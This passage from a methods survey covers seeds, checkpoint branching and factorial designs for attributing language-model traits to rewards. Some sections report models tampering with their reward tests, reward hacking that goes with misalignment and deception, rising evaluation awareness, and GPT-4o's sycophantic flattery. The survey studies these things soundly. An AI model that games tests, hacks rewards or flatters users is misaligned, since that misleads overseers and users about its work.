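The reward was the same whichever channel an agent used, so the choice of channel depended on chance. The first result also shows how agreement between seeds can mislead. Most agents chose the gem over the red line, which looked like a general preference for colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek believe that the backgrounds contributed to this pattern, because the textures were spread unevenly across the three colour channels. Without the textures, the results for red and green lines looked much more alike. Changing the line's colour and the backgrounds revealed this, whereas running more seeds would only have confirmed the original pattern.

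D'Amour and colleagues found, in several fields of machine learning, that retraining a model with a new seed can change its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs even when its ordinary test scores stay the same. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of runs for language models trained from scratch. It compares ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

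Average accuracy hardly varied between seeds, except in two runs with sudden jumps in training error. Individual answers were less stable, with agreement between seeds about halfway between chance and perfect, or roughly 60% on four-option questions. Measures of gender bias varied considerably, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that poor benchmarks were responsible; noisy measurements can make a stable trait appear to depend on the seed.

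Seeds can also separate stable traits from unstable ones within the same runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to reason in Greek, and repeated it with three seeds:

| Seed | Average accuracy | Answers without the requested final line | Share of Greek in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% | 100% |
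| 43 | 68.7% | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% | 100% |

The accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than any measured effect of changing the data or the training recipe. But all three models reasoned in Greek, which the original models never did. Three seeds are enough to establish a change that large and consistent, but far too few to compare recipes that differ by 3 points in accuracy.

### How many runs a comparison needs

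Suppose an experimenter trains $n$ models with one reward and $n$ with another, and the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$ in both groups. The standard error of the difference between the averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds and each reward gets five runs, the standard error of the difference between the two mean scores is 1.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.31 standard errors, or about 4.4 points, to either side of the observed difference, so it would include zero if that difference were 4 points.

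Planning an experiment requires more runs than this suggests, because the observed difference may fall short of the true one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. At Verma's standard deviation of 5 points, that means 16 runs per group for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. At a standard deviation of 3, the numbers fall to about 6, 16 and 36, although the formula is slightly too optimistic when $n$ is small. As Verma points out, $\sigma$ has to be the variation between independent runs. The fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next within a run is a different quantity, and so is the sampling error of the test.

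The same arithmetic limits what researchers can conclude from a small difference. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that with noise rates of up to 20% in programming, the average reward on held-out problems stayed within 1 point of the clean runs. But the confidence intervals allow for larger losses, so the paper doesn't claim to identify a level of noise that training can generally tolerate.

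### Pairing the seeds

Experimenters can often get more from the same number of runs by pairing them. They train both rewards with seed 1, both with seed 2 and so on, and analyse the difference within each pair. If the two runs in a pair tend to do well or badly together, with correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is

$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

*The Illusion of Diversity* compares GRPO with a new method, VEPO, using the same three seeds for both. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO scored 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points higher. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.17. Without pairing by seed, it would be about 0.76, based on the two methods' reported spreads of 0.46 and 0.60, and the same precision would require roughly 19 times as many seeds. Three pairs give only a rough estimate of the benefit of pairing.

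*PRISM* reports its main results from one seed, with its method 0.34 points ahead of supervised fine-tuning on a set of arithmetic problems. That lead did not persist across three pairs of runs, in which the method was ahead once, level once and behind once, with an average lead of 0.06 points.

Pairing doesn't always help. Two policies generate different rollouts after the first update, so a shared seed may soon stop making their results similar. If the paired results are uncorrelated, the paired analysis loses some precision because it uses only $n$ differences. In the example with five runs per reward, the half-width would rise from 4.4 to 5.3 points.

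An exact test on pairs does not assume that the scores are normally distributed. If the two rewards have the same effect, each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. Suppose five pairs differ by +1, +2, +2, +3 and +4 points. Of the $2^5=32$ ways to assign the signs, only two, all positive and all negative, give an average as far from zero as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

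With $n$ pairs, the p-value cannot fall below $2/2^n$, however large the differences are. Five pairs therefore cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. Six pairs can reach 0.031 and eight can reach 0.0078, the value Schulz obtained when the contingent copy came out ahead in all eight pairs. Eight pairs are still too few if the experimenter corrects for seven tests, since seven times 0.0078 is 0.055.

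With the three pairs in *The Illusion of Diversity*, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25. A conventional interval based on the normal distribution puts VEPO's lead between about 1.8 and 2.6 points. The interval is this narrow largely because of the assumed distribution, which three values are too few to check.

### What the seed should change

A seed can control several sources of randomness, and papers differ in which ones they vary. *DAGent* varied the order of the data and the adapters' initial values, while *PolyPythias* varied the initial weights of the whole network and how documents were combined into batches. In reinforcement learning from a fixed checkpoint, every run usually starts from the same weights, so the main sources of randomness are the order of the prompts and the sampling of rollouts.

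Any source of randomness that stays fixed across runs could produce a result that looks systematic. If eight runs all use the same order of prompts, they might agree because of that order. Varying every source at once shows how much the result would change if someone else repeated the training. The experimenter can vary one source and fix the rest to find out which source matters. Neither method covers chance in pretraining when all the runs start from one checkpoint.

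Hardware adds variation that no seed controls. Processors can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and so slightly changes the token probabilities. That can change a sampled token and everything after it. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on five computing clusters, scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points. If two rewards are run on different clusters, the effect of the reward is confounded with the effect of the hardware, so each cluster should run both.

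### When a few runs jump

The formulas based on averages work best when scores cluster around a typical value, but training runs sometimes split into successes and failures. Two of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs scored about 76% and the third scored 68.7%. In Mao and colleagues' most striking coin-flip experiment, half of the runs ended far above the rest. When runs split like this, hardly any of them score near the average, and one more success can shift it by several points.

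It is better to show every run and count how many pass a threshold chosen in advance. Comparing these counts also requires many runs. If four of eight runs pass the threshold under one reward and none of eight under the other, Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, gives a p-value of 0.077.

Rare outcomes are easy to miss. If a behaviour appears in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will show it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found one that still navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experimenter would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 500 runs.

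Reporting only the best of several runs overstates a method's average score, even without outliers. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five runs will be about 3.5 points above the mean on average, and the best of 20 about 5.6. If two methods are identical, comparing the best of five runs of one with a single run of the other will still show an average gain of about 3.5 points.

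Choosing a run by its score on a separate validation set keeps the test score from being inflated, but the chosen run may be no better than the others. For the smaller BERT model in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, the top 15% of runs on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. Validation scores were a better guide for the larger model, whose runs differed more in quality.

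The same bias arises when an experimenter picks the best checkpoint within one run. Verma describes a checkpoint of a search agent that scored 66.7% and 41.7% on about 36 questions from each of two sets. On 500 questions from each set, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

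## Following a behaviour across checkpoints and released versions

To find out when a trait appeared, experimenters save the weights at intervals during training and test each checkpoint on the same questions. Repeating the run with new seeds shows only how much the final models differ. Experimenters then compare changes in the trait with the reward, the number of training steps and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. If a trait keeps growing after the reward has levelled off, as answer length did under GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, it probably isn't a by-product of better performance.

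### Why curves that rise together prove little

Almost everything in a training run changes with time, so a behaviour can correlate with the reward across checkpoints without being caused by it. Suppose the reward at four evenly spaced checkpoints is 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, while answers average 400, 500, 600 and 700 tokens. Reward and answer length correlate perfectly, but both also correlate perfectly with the step number. They would correlate just as closely with anything else that rose steadily, such as prompt difficulty in a run that moves from easy problems to hard ones.

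Comparing the changes between checkpoints is a stricter test. If answers lengthen most in the intervals where the reward rises most, a shared trend isn't enough to explain the match. A common cause still could, such as the experimenter raising the limit on answer length partway through training.

Which curve moved first isn't conclusive either, because some tests detect small changes sooner than others. If a model shows a trait in 1% of its answers, a test of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing it. A change of that size would show up much earlier in the reward, which is averaged over thousands of rollouts.

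Widely spaced checkpoints can also mislead. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used GRPO to train two small models on programming problems where the models could tamper with the tests that decided their reward. The models often tried to tamper from the start, but mostly failed. Between about steps 10 and 25 they made fewer attempts and tried to solve the problems, and then they returned to tampering with a method that worked. The order was the same across five seeds for each model. A researcher who compared only steps 0 and 20 could have concluded that training discourages tampering, and one who compared only two checkpoints on either side of step 25 could have concluded that training teaches it.

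Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to tampering because they earned too little reward honestly. They tested this by limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner successful tampering began in both models. With easier problems, one model never returned to tampering, but the other did. These interventions are better evidence than the curves, but they don't completely isolate the effect of the reward. The limit also removes rollouts from the update, which changes the update's size and noise. Neither comparison uses a null reward or a different optimiser.

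### Steps and distance

The number of steps can be a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes four runs with a very low learning rate in which the KL distance from the reference policy was still about 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. In a successful run, the distance rose from 0.013 to 0.084. If a trait did not change during one of the four slow runs, that would not be evidence about the reward's effect, because the policy had barely changed.

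Distance does limit how much a behaviour can change. *TMS* (2026) proves that for any score between 0 and 1, the change in its average is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)}\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. A KL distance of 0.0002 therefore allows a change of at most 2 percentage points. But the formula needs the distance for whole answers, and many training programs log an average per token. At 0.0002 per token, an answer of 500 tokens has a distance of 0.1, and the limit rises to 45 points.

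Two policies can also be equally far from the initial policy and behave differently. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on several rewards and adjusted the learning rate so that each update moved the policy by a similar KL distance. The policies ended at similar distances from the initial one, so distance could not explain why some performed better than others. Studies of language models would benefit from the same control, because a new reward often changes the speed of training as well as its direction.

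### Continuing from one checkpoint with different rewards

Branching gives stronger evidence than tracking a single run. The experimenter copies one checkpoint and continues training it several times, with the reward kept, removed, replaced or reversed. The branches share an architecture and their history up to that checkpoint, and they can be compared at the same step, so a trend over time affects them all.

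In an invented example, a model trained to give correct answers averages 700 tokens at step 200. The experimenter trains it for another 100 steps under four rewards, with four continuations of each:

| Reward after step 200 | Average length at step 300 |
|---|---|
| Kept | 820 tokens |
| Removed (constant) | 700 tokens |
| Replaced (real rewards shuffled within each group) | 740 tokens |
| Reversed (wrong answers earn 1) | 640 tokens |

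The original run alone would show growth of 120 tokens. Comparing the branches lets us attribute 80 of those to the information in the reward and 40 to updates that occur even without it. Reversing the reward shortens the answers, which also supports the conclusion that this information affects length. If the standard deviation between continuations is 40 tokens, the standard error of each difference is about 28, so the 80-token effect is fairly secure but the 40-token effect could be chance.

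The comparison covers only the training after step 200. If answers stay long once the reward is removed, the reward may still have made them long earlier, because a learned behaviour can persist without continued reward. To find out what caused the behaviour, an experimenter has to branch the training run before the behaviour appears.

Everything else at the switch also has to be handled the same way in every branch. For example, Adam's running averages still contain gradients from the old reward. With common settings, these gradients make up less than 1% of the average of gradients after 44 steps, but their squares still make up about 90% of the average of squared gradients after 100 steps. The experimenter can keep these averages or reset them, as long as every branch does the same. If training uses a value model, the experimenter has to make a similar decision about it. *RHyVE* (2026)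 compares an abrupt change of reward with two alternatives, resetting the value model or using the old one to shape the new reward, and finds that they involve different trade-offs between stability and retaining what the policy learned.

Some published models trained from the same checkpoint differ in more than the reward. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) trained two models from one checkpoint and gave only one an added reward for answering in the right language and a penalty for repetition. But that model also trained on extra tasks in Indian languages, with 8 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, so a difference between the two models can't be attributed to the reward.

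When the reward changes partway through a run, the effect of the new reward is hard to separate from the effect of further training. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) first gave credit for using the requested language even when the answer was wrong, and 44% to 82% of all the reward went to wrong answers. The run then continued under a rule that withdrew this credit from wrong answers. Comparing it with a second run, which started from the same checkpoint and rewarded only correctness, helps to show the effect of the whole procedure. Isolating the effect of the rule change would also require a branch that kept the first rule for just as long.

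### Identical branches can end far apart

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured how much branches differ when the reward stays the same. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, rewarded only correct solutions, and measured how often the model admitted that a failed attempt had failed.

Researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150, including the optimiser and random-number generators. From it they trained ten continuations that differed only in the sampling of later rollouts. By step 300, the share of failures that the models admitted ranged from 11% to 88%. This was the widest spread in eight such tests; the median standard deviation across the eight was 10 points. With a standard deviation of that size, an experimenter would need about 16 continuations per branch for an 80% chance of detecting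 a true difference of 10 points.

Tracking one run would have been just as misleading. Across 20 full runs, the average rate of admission fell only slightly, from 67.7% before reinforcement learning to 62.8% after it, but the final rates ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below it. The final rates of eight PPO runs also varied, but less.

Feng and colleagues also branched on an optimiser setting. They took ten states from runs that penalised movement away from the reference policy on failed answers, and continued each with the penalty on or off. Leaving the penalty on cut the standard deviation in admission rates roughly in half and lowered accuracy by about 4 points, but did not detectably change the average admission rate. When they instead added the penalty at the branch point to runs trained without it, they could not establish a reduction in spread.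 The effect of a change can therefore depend on how the model was trained before the branch.

### Predicting how a new reward will change a policy

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest branching experiment on rewards, reported in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They started from six policies already trained for 600 steps on a reward model and made nine branches from each, for 54 runs in total. Eight branches used edited reward models that scored headers, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources higher or lower than before. The ninth used a placebo, a reward model retrained in the same way to reproduce the original scores. Comparing the edited branches with the placebo separates the effects of the edits from any side effects of retraining.

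Before starting the runs, Wang and colleagues sampled answers from each policy and scored them with the old and new reward models. They predicted the change in the average of a feature $f$, such as length, from

$$\Delta \bar f \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\ r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

where the covariance is between answers to the same prompt and $\kappa$ reflects how far training moves the policy. For example, suppose four answers have 400, 500, 600 and 700 tokens, and a new reward model raises the scores of the two longest by 0.2. The covariance is +10, so answers should grow, even if the edit was meant to reward something else that long answers tend to contain.

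Two edits were excluded after up to 48% of the answers reached the length limit. For the other six, the covariance method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes whose forecast had the same sign for every policy, and it explained 82% of the variation in formatting and length. A rival method, based on how much each reward model's score fell when a feature was deleted, did about as well on formatting but explained only 7% of the variation in length, compared with 84% for the covariance method.

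Two of the edits lowered the scores for closing summaries and differ only in how they treat formatting. The table gives the changes relative to the placebo after 160 to 200 steps, in standard deviations.

| Edit to the reward model | Headers and bold text | List markers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores for headers and lists | −1.45 | −0.19 | +1.28 |
| Higher scores for headers and lists | +1.26 | +2.05 | +2.01 |

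Answers got longer in both cases. The covariance method had predicted this because each edited reward model favoured longer answers more than the placebo did. An edit aimed at one feature can therefore change the reward for another.

Wang and colleagues also tracked how much the reward model overrated answers relative to two stronger reward models. Their forecast ranked the edits almost correctly by this measure after 20 to 30 steps (rank correlation 0.94), but by the end the order had largely reversed (−0.77). In a later, exploratory analysis, overrating had risen most in the branches that had moved furthest in KL distance.

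Reversing an edit did not simply reverse its effect. A separate test cut and raised the scores for formatting by equal amounts, with a KL penalty weight of 0.02. The policy's response was 1.27 times the forecast for the cut but only 0.35 times the forecast for the rise.

None of the branches used a null reward, so the experiment compares informative rewards with one another. In an optimiser control that used GRPO instead of RLOO, the method correctly predicted all 22 consistent changes, and the ranking by overrating reversed again.

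### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during a capabilities-focused training run at OpenAI. Those figures compare two points in a single run, so they can't show whether the increase came from the reward, the optimiser or something else that changed during the run.

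Longer reasoning is one possible explanation, because it gives a model more opportunities to mention a test. But if the chance of a mention per token stayed constant, the reasoning would have to become about 11 times as long to explain the whole rise. Repeating the same stretch of training with shuffled rewards would show whether the information in the reward mattered.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared Olmo 3 models at four stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the final "Think" version, which reasons before answering. Another language model graded the answers for signs of awareness. The table gives the percentage of answers that received each grade.

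| Model and grade | Base | Fine-tuned | DPO | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, weak or ambiguous | 0.17 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 3.03 |
| 7B, explicit or strategic | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 32B, weak or ambiguous | 0.37 | 3.30 | 3.70 | 5.97 |
| 32B, explicit or strategic | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Heidari and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies evaluation awareness, but the increase consists entirely of weak or ambiguous signs. Explicit signs were too rare at every stage to show a reliable trend, though if anything they became rarer. The stages also differ in data, training objective and output format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a reward.

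The choice of measure can also change when a trait appears to develop. The direction in the models' internal activations that separates tests from ordinary use hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning, while the 32B model's verbal signs of evaluation awareness kept increasing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) similarly found that different measures of evaluation awareness barely correlate.

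### When reward hacking begins

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that measures of misalignment rose when a model began to hack its reward in production programming environments. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, three changes reduced the misalignment: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable ("inoculation prompting").

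Inoculation prompting is especially informative because it changes the prompt but not the reward. If it reduces misalignment, the reward can't be the whole cause. However, none of the three changes uses a null reward or a different optimiser, so they don't show whether the same reward would have this effect under another algorithm.

Other studies found a weaker link. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, those models hacked rewards consistently but became misaligned inconsistently. Starting to hack rewards evidently does not produce misalignment in every model and environment.

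The result also depends on the test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined OpenAI models trained to hack rewards in programming. The models scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but deception increased substantially on three other tests, except that the smaller model, o3-mini, showed no substantial increase on one of them.

### Developers' accounts of released models

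Developers sometimes trace a trait in a released model to part of its reward. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described several changes that may have acted together, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

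When OpenAI withdrew the update, it reversed every change at once, so the withdrawal can't show which one was responsible. OpenAI's account doesn't describe a run that left out only the new reward. OpenAI also had no specific test for sycophancy before release, so it had no sycophancy curve to compare with the reward. It fairly called its explanation an early assessment.

The evidence is better in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which investigates why its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. The "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the mentions were about 78 times as common per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. These figures alone don't show that the reward was the cause, because the setting's prompt asked for playful language.

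OpenAI compared the rewards for different outputs on the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to outputs that did not. This comparison is similar to the covariance that Wang and colleagues used for their forecasts, and it shows directly that the reward favoured such mentions. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

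The account is less conclusive about how the habit spread. OpenAI suggests that model outputs containing the words ended up in the data for later supervised fine-tuning, and it found many such examples in GPT-5.5's data. It then removed the reward and filtered the training data at the same time, so a later decline could not be attributed to either change alone. It does not report a run without the reward or one with a different optimiser.

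Outsiders can't rerun either model's training or reconstruct the developer's logs and reward scores, so they have to rely on the evidence the developer chooses to publish. An account that includes the reward's scores for matched outputs deserves more confidence than one that only describes a trait appearing after a change. A comparison of two training branches, one with the suspected reward and one without, would be stronger still.

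### Which models outsiders can study

Ai2 publishes intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. Mao and colleagues used OLMo 2 checkpoints from as early as 5 billion tokens into pretraining, and Heidari and colleagues used Olmo 3 models from successive later stages. Golechha and colleagues released code, data and model checkpoints from their reward-hacking experiments.

Checkpoints from pretraining can show whether a trait was present before reinforcement learning, and later checkpoints can narrow down when it arose. To start a new branch partway through reinforcement learning, outsiders need weights saved during that stage, along with the prompts and the code that calculates the reward. To continue the original run exactly, they also need the state of the optimiser and the random-number generators, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

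## Factorial designs and what the difference between two runs estimates

Training copies of one checkpoint with different rewards but the same optimiser shows what each reward does under that optimiser. A reward's effect may be larger or smaller with another optimiser. Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards left accuracy flat under RLOO but changed it under GRPO. A factorial experiment tests every combination of reward and optimiser to find such interactions.

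### A two-by-two example

In this invented example, each cell gives the percentage of outputs that show some trait, averaged over many seeds:

| Reward | Optimiser A | Optimiser B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 40% | 30% |
| Random | 25% | 10% |
| Effect of the true reward | +15 points | +20 points |

The true reward adds 15 points over the random reward under optimiser A and 20 under optimiser B, so the interaction is 5 points. Comparing the optimisers gives the same interaction, because A exceeds B by 10 points with the true reward and by 15 with the random one.

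The reward's share of the 30-point gap between the lowest and highest cells depends on which factor is changed first. Starting from the random reward and optimiser B, changing the reward first adds 20 points and changing the optimiser then adds 10, so the reward accounts for two thirds of the gap. Changing the optimiser first adds 15 points and changing the reward then adds another 15, so the reward accounts for half. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them gives 58%, but splitting the interaction equally is only a convention. It is more informative to report the reward's effect under each optimiser, which is 20 points with optimiser B and 15 with the other.

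Whether two factors interact can also depend on the scale. If a reward raises a trait from 10% to 20% under one optimiser and from 20% to 40% under another, it doubles the trait both times, but the increases are 10 and 20 percentage points.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, calculated shares of this kind for the effect of an architecture. Small agents with a limited view searched a grid for a red ball under a time limit. Agents with an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, had a success rate 34 percentage points higher than agents with a small network that had no memory. Reveron-Fonseca attributes 9% of the gap to the LSTM's larger size, 78% to knowing how much time has passed, and 13% to whatever else the LSTM does.

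These shares come from enlarging the memoryless network first (+3.2 points) and then giving it a clock (+26.6). The paper's other comparisons allow the reverse order, in which the clock adds 28.8 points and size adds 1.0, so the clock's share rises to 84% and the share for size falls to 3%. The order makes little difference here because the interaction is only about 2 points.

A missing cell can matter more. The experiment had no LSTM with both its memory and a clock. Erasing the LSTM's memory at every step cut success from 95.0% to 67.0%, and giving the erased network a clock raised success by 24 points. If the two effects added up in percentage points, an LSTM with both would succeed 119% of the time, so they must interact on that scale. They could still add up on the log-odds scale, where the predicted success rate would be about 99%.

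### What "true minus random" measures

Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that part of the difference between runs with true and random rewards can arise without an answer key. A model can improve when the program rewards the most common answer in each group, as long as that answer is usually right.

Gao therefore compares four conditions: a frozen model, coin-flip rewards, majority-vote rewards and true rewards. If $a_F$, $a_R$, $a_M$ and $a_T$ are the resulting accuracies, then

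$$a_T-a_F=\underbrace{(a_R-a_F)}_{\text{null}}+\underbrace{(a_M-a_R)}_{\text{elicitation}}+\underbrace{(a_T-a_M)}_{\text{reward design}}$$

Most of the results come from a simulator. Its main setting is the strength of the model's prior, meaning the probability that, before training, the model's most common answer to a problem is correct. The table gives the terms in percentage points, and the last column is the reward design term divided by the true minus random term.

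| Prior strength | Null | Elicitation | Reward design | True minus random | Reward-design share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.3 | −7.6 | +26.9 | 19.3 | 139% |
| 0.35 | −0.2 | −5.3 | +34.8 | 29.5 | 118% |
| 0.50 | 0.0 | +7.9 | +20.7 | 28.7 | 72% |
| 0.65 | −0.2 | +17.1 | +4.8 | 21.8 | 22% |
| 0.80 | −0.2 | +11.6 | +0.7 | 12.2 | 5% |

With a weak prior, majority voting reinforces wrong answers and lowers accuracy. The true reward's share of the total gain then exceeds 100%, because it includes making up that loss. With a strong prior, majority voting accounts for nearly all of the gain.

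The difference between a run with true rewards and a run with random rewards correctly estimates the effect of replacing coin flips with an answer checker, though Gao calls it a biased estimate of the effect of reward design. Estimating what the checker adds over majority voting requires comparing the true-reward run with a majority-voting run instead.

The decomposition is exact whichever reward is used as the intermediate step, because the intermediate terms cancel. In Shao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a coin-flip reward added 21.4 points, a format reward added 13.8 and the true reward added 29.1. Using the format reward as the intermediate step splits the 7.7-point difference between the coin-flip and true rewards into −7.6 and +15.3, so the "reward-design share" is 15.3/7.7, or 199%. The exact sum does not justify concluding that checking answers accounts for twice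 the gain.

The null term was large in the same experiments, although it was near zero in the simulator. Majority-vote labels added 27.1 points, so the three terms are 21.4, 5.7 and 2.0 points. The first, the gain from coin-flip rewards, is 74% of the total. The match to Gao's conditions is approximate, because the majority-vote labels came from the starting model and stayed fixed. The simulator represents each problem by a single number, so training can't spread a habit such as writing code from one problem to another. Its negligible null term is therefore weak evidence about language models that have such habits.

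Some of the simulator's results are also inconsistent. A separate test at a prior strength of 0.25 found an elicitation term of +0.6 points, which Gao describes as close to the point where the sign changes. But the table has clearly negative values on both sides of 0.25, at 0.20 and 0.35.

Gao then trained two small language models with GRPO and tested them on 50 school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved two more problems when rewarded by majority voting than by coin flips, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved one fewer. Gao interprets this as the predicted change of sign between a strong and a weak prior. But before training, Llama, which supposedly has the weak prior, solved 25 of the problems, while Qwen solved 22. Gao acknowledges errors of a few points and relies on the signs of the differences, but those signs depend on only one or two problems.

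A factorial experiment in the simulator tests whether the reward's effect depends on the prior. It crosses the reward (true or majority) with the prior (0.80 or 0.35) and with a filter that discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The filter made no difference, as expected, since GRPO already gives those groups zero advantage. The paper reports effects of 0.091 for the reward, 0.231 for the prior and −0.089 for their interaction.

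It defines an interaction ratio as the interaction divided by the reward's effect, but the 0.385 it reports is 0.089/0.231, which divides by the prior's effect. The stated definition gives 0.089/0.091, or about 0.98, so the interaction is almost as large as the reward's average effect. These numbers agree with the earlier table if each is half the difference between two levels, as regression coefficients often are. The true reward then beats majority voting by $2(0.091+0.089)=0.36$ with the weak prior and by $2(0.091-0.089)=0.004$ with the strong one, so the average advantage of about 0.18 (18 points) is far from the advantage with either prior.

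### Changing the starting checkpoint deliberately

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* varies the prior in real language models by fine-tuning them to be more or less likely to produce a particular film quotation, and then rewards the quotation. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, models that already tended to produce it learned quickly, but models that never produced it learned nothing because no rollout earned a reward. An unmodified Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then began to learn. Qwen3-1.7B, which produced it about 0.5% of the time, failed to learn.

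The paper reports that a reward with partial credit for similar text can teach a quotation that the starting model almost never produces. Partial credit can therefore determine whether a model with a weak prior learns at all, but it makes little difference when the prior is strong. Because fine-tuning changed the prior within the same model, this is better evidence than a comparison between model families would be.

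The paper also crosses random rewards with narrow and broad sets of prompts, and concludes that the effect of random rewards depends on the breadth of the prompts. But the narrow sets had 100 prompts and the broad ones 10,000, so the difference could be due to either the number of prompts or their variety.

### Two optimisers and two credit schemes

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, used a factorial design to find out why small networks failed to learn the hidden state of a task. In the parity task, the network and a random process write 0s and 1s, with the order of turns chosen at random. The network earns a reward if the final number of 1s is even, so it needs to track whether the count so far is odd or even. The mod 3 task rewards binary numbers divisible by 3, which requires tracking the remainder.

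The grid crossed two algorithms, A2C (REINFORCE with a learned baseline) and PPO, with two ways of crediting each action. Broadcast credit assigns the final reward equally to every step, while discounted credit gives earlier steps less. The table gives results for a recurrent network over five seeds, with 95% bootstrap intervals. Reward is a fraction of the best achievable, and random play would earn 0.67 on parity and 0.48 on mod 3. The probe gap is a linear probe's accuracy in identifying the hidden state minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

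| Optimiser and credit | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Mod 3: reward | Mod 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, broadcast | 0.66 ± 0.04 | +0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | +0.02 ± 0.01 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 ± 0.07 | +0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | +0.15 ± 0.12 |
| PPO, broadcast | 0.79 ± 0.14 | +0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | +0.34 ± 0.01 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 ± 0.11 | +0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.80 ± 0.18 | +0.21 ± 0.12 |

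On parity, switching from A2C to PPO raises the probe gap by 0.12 or 0.18, depending on the credit scheme. Switching from broadcast to discounted credit raises it by only 0.01 or 0.07. Allchin's conclusion that the optimiser matters more is right for this task.

In Mod 3, discounting raises the probe gap by 0.13 under A2C and lowers it by 0.13 under PPO. The average effect of the credit scheme is therefore zero, which would suggest that the scheme doesn't matter. PPO's advantage over A2C shrinks from 0.32 with broadcast credit to 0.06 with discounted credit. If the intervals are roughly symmetric, the interaction is −0.26 ± 0.17. It is probably real, although bootstrap intervals from five runs tend to be too narrow.

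The interaction may also depend on batch size. When Allchin trained PPO on mod 3 with a discount factor of 0.99 and twice as many episodes per update, the probe gap was +0.36, as good as with broadcast credit in the grid.

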